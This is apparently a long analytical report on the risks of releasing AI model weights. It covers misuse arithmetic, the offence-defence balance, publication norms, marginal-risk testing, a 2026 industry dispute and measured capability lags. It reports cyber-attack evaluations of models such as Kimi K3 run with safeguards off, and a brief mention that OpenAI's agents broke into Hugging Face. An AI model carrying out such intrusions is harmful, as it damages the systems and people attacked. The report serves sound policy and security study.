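The curse concerns how often someone releases something harmful, not how bad the harm could be. Nick Bostrom, one of the three philosophers, considers the worst case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

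Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he had no way of knowing that the materials for a bomb would be so hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In that scenario, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and other people would have found the secret anyway. No government could have confiscated all the glass, so sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city.

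Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that almost everyone abhors, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

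An AI model could matter here by making a difficult attack easier. The attack would not need to be as easy as in the battery and glass example, because the more destructive each attack is, the fewer people have to be capable of it.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims that universal surveillance would be necessary if a sufficiently terrible black ball existed. Critics often accuse him of advocating such surveillance, but a commenter in the forum discussion *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that his claim is only conditional. He also suggests narrower protections, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine.

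Bostrom's urn is a poor guide to the probability of a dangerous invention, because nobody knows how many black balls it contains. The metaphor also makes inventions look independent, when one may cancel another's danger. Bostrom allows for this by saying that a vulnerability closes once people have an affordable protection, so the danger depends largely on how long the protection takes to arrive.

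### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to separate the danger of misuse from the danger of accidents. Suppose 100 million people use a model and one in a million of them wants to commit a serious attack. That makes 100 would-be attackers. If 1% of them succeed, the expected number of attacks is one. (By the formula for the curse, the chance of at least one is 63%.)

Now suppose that everyone, including the well-meaning majority, gives the model ten tasks a month, and that one task in a million ends in a serious accident. A billion tasks a month would then produce 1,000 serious accidents.

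| Assumptions (all illustrative) | Expected attacks | Accidents a month |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 1,000 |
| One user in 100,000 is malicious | 10 | 1,000 |
| Only 0.1% of attackers succeed | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| One task in 10 million goes wrong | 1 | 100 |
| Ten times as many users | 10 | 10,000 |
| One million users, chosen at random | 0.01 | 10 |

Nobody knows well what share of users are malicious or how often they succeed, and the number of attacks depends on both. The table's estimate is also based on attackers being spread evenly among users, which is unlikely. A determined attacker will try to get access anyway, perhaps with a false name or a leaked copy, so cutting the number of users by 99% may cut the number of attackers by much less. The hundred-millionth user is also probably less likely to be an attacker than one of the first few thousand, so wider access may add fewer attackers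 than the table's estimate.

The number of accidents depends on how many tasks the model performs and on its error rate, which the developer can lower by improving the model. If use grows tenfold and the error rate falls tenfold, the number of accidents stays the same. Accidents and attacks can't simply be added together, because a single attack might kill thousands of people, while a typical accident might delete a database.

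The calculation also leaves out attacks that would have succeeded without the model, and the use of the model for defence. If 0.8% of these attackers would have succeeded with older tools, the model adds only 0.2 expected attacks. The other 99,999,900 users include the people who run hospitals, banks and software companies, who can use the model to defend against attacks.

### When more effort helps the defender

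Whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers depends on the offence-defence balance, which scholars of war studied long before AI. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how this balance changes when both sides increase their efforts equally. In the cases they modelled, the extra effort helps the attacker at first, then the defender as both sides' efforts keep growing.

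One of their models concerns "zero days", flaws in software that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and repairs *D*, each searching at random. Any flaw the attacker finds has a *D*/*N* chance of being one that the defender has repaired, so the attacker can expect to keep

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

usable flaws. With ten flaws in the program, and both sides starting with two discoveries each, the model gives these results:

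| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defender finds as many | Usable flaws if the defender still finds two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.0 |

A tool that raises the number of flaws each side finds from two to four makes the defender less safe, but one that lets both sides find every flaw makes the defender completely safe. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, and the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. As the defender gets closer to finding every flaw, fewer are left for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because an invader can walk around it, so most of the benefit comes from building the second half.

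This is probably the best theoretical argument for giving everyone a powerful AI model for finding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's theoretical model strengthens it slightly. They find that the defender gains if both sides tend to discover the same flaws, which might well happen if both use the same AI system. But the argument also implies a dangerous transition period, and it depends on programmers not adding new flaws faster than defenders can find the old ones.

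It also assumes that defenders make the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises this objection about organisations that lag behind in security, whose position appears in the right-hand column of the table. A small hospital may have the same access to a model as its attackers, but that doesn't help if nobody there has time to use the model or install the fixes.

Some dangers may never reach the stage at which more effort helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence would reach it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that even a very capable model of proteins may not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, though one study is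 weak evidence for such an important claim.

"The balance" is also ambiguous. It can mean how easy attacks are, how much damage they do or how tempting they look, and a new tool may change these in different directions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes this point and concludes that it is more useful to find ways to help defenders than to work out who is ahead. One obvious way is to give defenders a model before everyone else gets it.

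### Publishing dangerous knowledge

In 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay borrowed their objections from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. They argued that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that the delay was pointless.

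Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether arguments that hold for software flaws also hold for AI. Publishing knowledge helps attackers only if they can apply it and couldn't have found it themselves. It helps most the people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. What a developer publishes also affects who benefits. A scientific insight is most useful to experts, working code helps the less skilled, and model weights help people who can't afford to train their own.

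Publication helps defenders only if a remedy exists and can be distributed cheaply. Software flaws often meet both conditions, because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every customer over the internet. Flaws in locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Publishing a centrifuge design for enriching uranium helps defenders even less, because the design doesn't help anyone build better protection against nuclear weapons.

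Shevlane and Dafoe think that much AI misuse is like exploiting a flaw in a lock, which is harder to fix than a flaw in software. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, they exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no software patch can change. Automatic detectors offer only limited help. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was retrained on many of them.

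They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security, and they acknowledge that the other benefits of open science might still justify publication. Their reasoning also implies that the case for sharing a model depends on what it can do. Defenders can patch the flaws that a model finds in programs, so the case for sharing such a model is better than the case for sharing one that clones voices.

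In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe extend the framework to accidents, with a careless user in place of the attacker. The best defence is then usually to fix the technology itself. This favours delaying release, because a developer can no longer fix every copy of a model once it has published the weights.

### The test of marginal risk

People who oppose restrictions often reply that frightening examples prove little, because a model that can describe a deadly virus adds no danger if an encyclopedia describes it equally well. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this argument into a test of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing sources, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

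The test has six steps. An analyst first describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The next two steps are to establish how serious the threat is without open-weight models and how society already defends against it. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, the fifth is to ask how easily defenders could adapt, and the last is to state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. They add that an incomplete study may still be right, but can't by itself show that open-weight models have increased the risk.

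Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight ones. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but people could now adapt an open-weight image generator to depict a particular person and share the adapted model with others who had no skill. The harm to victims was already well documented. Since these generators could run on a phone, they thought it was too late to stop them spreading and recommended action against the adapted models and the websites that distribute the images.

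A low estimate from early 2024 is weak evidence about later models with stronger hacking abilities. The judgement about security flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on the balance between attackers and defenders not changing dramatically as models improved. By August 2026, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, OpenAI was releasing one model to selected defenders first, and had announced that another, Astra, might have reached its "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

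Using the previous release as the baseline can hide how much risk builds up over several releases. Suppose ten developers each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. Each release adds little, but together they raise the chance by a full percentage point, which in the worked example would double the number of attacks. To avoid this problem, Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ignore the excuse that someone else will publish soon, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

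Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect dangers nobody has thought of, and that it doesn't compare the risk of publishing a model with the benefits or with the drawbacks of keeping it private.

### What restriction costs

Restricting access may do the most harm by concentrating power. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to proposals for licensing the most advanced models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a pen is, so the only way to make a model safe is to keep it from the public and offer a filtered service instead. The few people with the full model would then have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments supposed to regulate them.

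Howard also expected attempts to restrict access to fail. Weights are easy to copy, so they would attract thieves, blackmailers and spies. Any large company or government could also afford to build its own model, since he thought a leading one cost about $100 million at the time. Restriction would therefore leave law-abiding people with filtered versions of models that the rich and the unscrupulous could use unfiltered.

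The misuse calculations above leave this out because they count only outsiders as possible attackers. If only five companies hold a model, few people can abuse it, but an abuser who runs one of those companies faces almost nobody with comparable tools. Even a well-behaved company has considerable power. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, which matters more as people rely on it more for information. A hosted service can therefore reach a billion people while very few people control it.

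Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the marginal-risk test, argue for building resilience rather than restricting access. Howard summarises five dangers they expect from licensing. If everyone depends on a handful of models, a single security flaw or set of biases affects everyone. The companies that own the models can also decide what counts as acceptable speech, influence public opinion and capture their regulators. Meltdown and Spectre are a precedent for the shared security flaw. These two processor flaws exposed a huge number of computers in 2018 because so many used chips of similar design.

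Resilience in this sense means strengthening the defences that work whatever tools the attacker has. An email filter, for example, can block fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Howard applies this idea to biology, and argues that securing every machine that prints DNA would be a big job, but much smaller than policing every computer. Although Bostrom fears too much freedom and Howard too little, Bostrom's proposal for DNA synthesis is almost the same.

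Resilience works best against harms that are frequent and survivable, since people learn from each one. It helps less against an attack that is catastrophic the first time. Open weights also do less for equality than their supporters sometimes suggest. Kapoor and colleagues point out that open weights are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few firms that supply chips and computing power.

### The dispute of July and August 2026

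These arguments became more important commercially and politically in July 2026, when a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the Trump administration was considering action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

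Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Hugging Face and Suleyman's employer, Microsoft, answered on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter concedes his central point, that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to their attackers', and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure" which outsiders couldn't inspect. Google and OpenAI signed soon after. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not, and critics accused it of protecting its business.

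Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied within days in a post the company published. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He added that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would be pointless, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, while even the fastest vaccination campaign takes years. He wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle the matter case by case.

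Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, took the opposite view on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would improve. Likewise, if only one person had superhuman hacking ability, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, they would use it to secure their systems. He added that the authorities and other defenders will have more computing power than criminals, and that restricting what individuals may use leads to centralisation.

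The comparison with lawyers is weaker than it looks, because each side in court faces one known opponent, under a judge and with a right of appeal, while a hacker can choose the weakest of a million targets. Even if defenders have more computing power in total, that does little to protect a target that spent nothing on defense. In his essay, Zuckerberg partly addresses this by proposing that AI companies help the government secure critical infrastructure and give it early versions of new models during training.

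His most concrete evidence is Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July. He says the company relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities afterward. This is an example of the defensive use that the letter describes, and the attacking agents came from a company that keeps its best models closed. In such an emergency, the victim can run open-weight models on its own machines without sending sensitive data to another company. A hosted model may also refuse to help, since a request to examine an attack can look much like a request to commit one. But one repair can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and approved access to a stronger closed model might have served Hugging Face just as well.

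David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute attacked the idea of balance in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. Cold War strategists spent careers trying to keep a nuclear balance stable between two main players, he wrote, and Zuckerberg was proposing one with 8.3 billion. Deterrence works on opponents who can be identified and have something to lose, which isn't true of an anonymous hacker or of Bostrom's people who would destroy civilisation whatever the consequences. Wroe also feared a period of "carnage" before any balance arrived, much like the one in the middle rows of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

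Wroe's comparison with handing out guns is less fair, because a model that finds flaws can also repair everyone's defences, unlike a gun. He is more persuasive when he argues that the alternative to open access doesn't have to be secret control by a few companies, and he favours regulation by elected and accountable governments. That answers Howard in principle, although such governments would still have to regulate companies that understand the technology better than they do.

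Zuckerberg's argument is weakest on biology. He notes in his essay that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He recommends controlling physical materials, approving new treatments faster, and changing strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objected that this is not a plan for an engineered pandemic, because the first example could be the catastrophe. In Collingridge's terms, waiting for examples makes sense only if mistakes are corrigible.

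Almost everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and Newton found that Zuckerberg's proposals closely matched Meta's commercial interests. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give evidence more weight than the companies' assurances.

The two executives' practical proposals were more alike than their philosophies. Both opposed a ban on open-weight models, supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, and wanted some scrutiny before release. They differed mainly about delay. Amodei would make release depend on passing a test, whereas Zuckerberg warned that the United States could lose its lead if its models were held back for even a month. Testers can measure before release what a model enables an attacker to do, but it is much harder to test in advance whether millions of defenders will use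 the same model, and how quickly.

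## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread

Several research groups have measured the capability lag, the delay before an open-weight model matches a closed one. Most recent estimates fall between three and eight months, though the groups often measure different things.

### How to measure a lag

To measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models, researchers score them all on one scale and count the days since a closed model first scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026. Kimi scored 337 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis maintains for comparisons over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, so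 the lag had grown to 93 days, and Anthropic's newest model stood at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

Even in this simple case, the answer depends on which date one uses. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that Moonshot had offered the model through its own service since 23 October. By that date, a second company could sell the ability, which gives a count of 52 days. The count is 64 days if it runs until the first developer's control stopped mattering, because Moonshot could still monitor its users and cut them off until the weights came out.

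The 93-day lag measures how long ago closed models first reached the ability that open-weight models have now. Nobody can yet tell how long open-weight models will take to match Anthropic's newest model. If closed models have just made a large jump, the next lag may be longer.

Placing models on one scale is the harder part, because old tests become too easy and different models take different tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government body that evaluates AI models, borrows a solution from the design of school exams, called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

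*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. CAISI sets the scale so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI gave that model 800 points and gave 1,260 to OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

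Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores have wide margins of error. Epoch AI put Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 151.6, with a plausible range from 148 to 159. That range covers most of the leading closed models of the previous eight months. The central estimate lies between GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), from November 2025. K2.6's lag behind closed models is therefore about eight months if measured from GPT-5's release, or five if measured from Gemini 3 Pro's.

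### What the studies found

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot, and it disappeared for a while in the summer of 2024 because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B scored as well as the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI used a somewhat different calculation and found an average lag of four months.

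Hacking skills matter more for misuse than general ability does, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models for them since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it.

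CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's hacking skills were close to those of Opus 4.6, but put its overall ability on par with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 had the best hacking score of any open-weight model and was six to seven months behind.

| Study | Date | What it compared | Lag |
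|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3.5 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
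| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test alone can change a model's estimated lag behind closed models from two months to eight, as happened when several groups tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put it level with closed models that were about two months old. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it matched a model five months older. On AISI's main simulated attack, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best model at hacking when it came out. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months.

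Much of that difference comes from private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 96% and 97% on three public sets of competition mathematics problems, about the same as the best American models. PortBench, a private CAISI test, requires a model to rewrite a working program in another programming language. DeepSeek's model scored 44% on it, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

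One explanation is that developers train towards the public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article on the Chinese laboratories, reports that AI companies commonly buy training data for whichever tests they are behind on. Another explanation is that the public tests have become too easy. If every model scores over 95%, the test can't show which is best. Either way, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI gives this as a reason its own figure may be too low.

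Developers' announcements deserve more skepticism. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai figures in which GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws. Two months later, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months across hacking tests.

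The measured lag also depends on the length of the tasks. GLM-5.2 appeared further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, perhaps because a model can be good at each step of an attack and still lose track of its plan halfway through. AISI has less confidence in the results for long attacks, because it has few of these tests and can't always tell whether a model stopped for lack of hacking skill or persistence. The lag differs for other abilities. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

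Testers must also decide how much work a model may do on each task, usually by limiting its tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. AISI allowed five attempts at each short task with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then checked a larger set of tasks with 50 million tokens each. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones, so the limit doesn't explain AISI's result.

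But models given the same token limit can differ greatly in cost. AISI estimates that one simulated attack with 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance that at least one worked. Repeated attempts don't help, though, when the model lacks a skill that the attack requires, because it fails at the same step every time.

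Finally, the measured lag depends on what counts as one model "matching" another. In its 2026 study, Epoch AI counted a match if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of simulations that allowed for errors in the scores. This is generous to open-weight models. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. With the stricter rule and an allowance for private tests, Epoch's result is not far from CAISI's eight months. For the first half of 2026, six to eight months was probably a better estimate than four of how long a closed developer could keep an ability scarce.

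### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's figures fell between 2025 and 2026, but that trend may not continue. In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, who co-founded a company that runs AI models for customers, fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index of ability and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026 (Dborin, 2026, *Prediction*). He didn't believe this result, and when he repeated the calculation for 18 separate tests, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of three months on a related index from Artificial Analysis.

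Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, better describe the lag as moving in cycles. A leading company discovers a new way to train models and jumps ahead, then its rivals work out what it did and catch up. They count three such eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). In each era after the first, open-weight models took about half as long as in the previous era to match the first closed model of the new kind. Three eras are few from which to infer a trend, and matching the first model of an era is easier than matching the latest.

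Figures from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also look like a cycle. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that closed models led open ones by 8 percentage points on average in January 2024, by half a point that August and by almost nothing in February 2025. By mid-2026 the lead had risen to 3.3 points. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no obvious motive to report that the gap had reopened.

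AISI warned in July that the shorter lag it had measured might not last. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, and no open-weight model had yet matched them. The longer lag that Epoch AI found in October would be consistent with closed models pulling ahead again, though the two organisations use different tests and their ranges overlap.

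All of these figures compare one public release with another. According to Interconnects, OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have much better models in-house than the Chinese laboratories do. Interconnects estimates that the two companies take months to release a finished model, while Z.ai probably takes days. The lag is therefore longer than any of the published figures if it is measured from the day a closed developer first has an ability. The developer can use the extra months to warn defenders before anyone outside has the model.

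### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Within hours it became the first Chinese model to top a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The British and American institutes had eleven days to test it before anyone could download it.

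The joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) came out on 23 July. Its main test, called The Last Ones, was a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and could use 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
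| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help once someone had given it access. Their simulation was easier than a real network because nobody was defending it, the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through.

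They also used ExploitBench, a test built on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model receives a flaw and must turn it into the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The evaluators called their quick assessment preliminary, and could run only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

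K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. The institutes had asked for the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full abilities. Ordinary customers of those companies would have faced filters that the testers didn't. The figures of 17 and 28.5 therefore compare the models' abilities, and they overstate how much more help an attacker could get from an American model on its public terms than from K3.

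The natural baseline for the marginal risk of publishing K3 is GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 and could occasionally complete the whole task.

The case also shows that a model can lag much further behind in one skill than in another. K3 led a coding leaderboard but fell well short of the best models at hacking. Moonshot then deliberately widened the difference in K3.1 Pro by removing material about hacking from the training data, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills*. In the company's own test, the published model solved 81% of hacking problems, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the restriction. The reduction was modest, but Moonshot made it before release, when a developer of open weights still has some control.

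### How abilities reach other developers

A second developer can acquire an ability by doing its own research, following published methods, buying similar training data or distilling another model. Cheaper computing helps with all of these, because a company can repeat an experiment that only its richest rival could afford a year or two earlier.

To distil a stronger model, a developer collects its answers to many questions and trains another model on them. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful. DeepSeek did this openly with its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. It published R1 together with a version of Qwen, a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that it had trained further on R1's outputs.

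How much control makers have over the spread of capabilities depends partly on how much rivals rely on distillation. Anyone who wants to distil a closed model has to use the developer's service, so the developer can look for accounts that harvest answers and block them. If distillation accounts for most of the catching up, closed developers could lengthen the lag by policing their customers better, but they can do little if rivals mostly train models independently.

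The evidence is mostly circumstantial but favours independent work. Interconnects argues that distillation is not the major factor in Z.ai's progress. GLM-5.3 started from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the improvement entirely to much more training on practice tasks with automatic feedback. A company can't get those tasks, or the systems to run them at scale, by copying another model's answers. Interconnects gives more weight to Z.ai's skilled staff, quick releases, attention to public tests and concentration on programming. It also mentions reports that American firms sell training tasks to Chinese laboratories, possibly the same tasks that American developers use, which would let abilities spread without passing through a closed developer's service.

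K3.1 Pro went on sale 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1, which it matched on Raschka's scale. Moonshot is unlikely to have simply copied Fable 5.1, because it would have had less than two months to collect the model's answers, train on them and test the result. It could still have distilled older models, which it could have used for longer.

On the other side, Cloutier and colleagues list distillation as one reason no method stays secret for long. Interconnects itself cites research in which simple techniques extracted the hidden reasoning of leading closed models, and calls it puzzling that American companies have been slow to prevent this. A laboratory that distils a rival's model against its terms of service has a strong incentive not to disclose it. Distillation seems to shorten the lag somewhat, but stopping it completely would probably still leave several capable competitors.

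### From published weights to a home computer

Anyone can download published weights, but many people can't run them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes Kimi K3's requirements, drawing on a Mozilla report from September 2026. The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses 64 or more specialised AI chips. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points lower than the best of any size, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points lower. The usual lag of about four months therefore applies to people who can use a data centre.

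In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models of any kind within a year. An ability that a closed developer announces today could therefore reach well-equipped organisations in three to eight months and hobbyists with a good gaming computer within about a year. Epoch's finding concerns general ability, and hacking skills that depend on long stretches of work may take longer to reach small models. Still, GLM-5.3 has about a third as many weights as Kimi K3, which suggests a move towards smaller models.

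People often don't need to own the hardware to use an open-weight model, because many companies rent out computers or sell access to models they run themselves. Business Standard reports Mozilla's estimate that performance comparable to GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now, a fiftyfold drop, or a little under fourfold a year. A hosting company can monitor its customers and close their accounts much as a developer can, but there are many such companies, and an attacker who rents a bare server and installs the model is harder to notice.

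### What people do with the models

A lag doesn't measure how many people use open or closed models, who they are or whether they do any harm. The available figures on use are mixed. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes programmers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 were open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware, but closed models earned 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. Among large enterprises, Mozilla found 73% using closed models and 57% using open ones, so many use both. None of these figures would include a criminal running a downloaded model on a private machine.

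AISI sees the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get equivalent models without safeguards. Four to seven months is long enough to patch software but not to develop a vaccine, and the lag helps only defenders who have access to the closed models and staff to use them.

A model that trails the best ones can still do harm. GLM-5.3 was half a year or more behind the best closed models, but Epoch AI found that it could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was about a month old when Hugging Face used it in July to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

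## Experiments on safeguards that last after release

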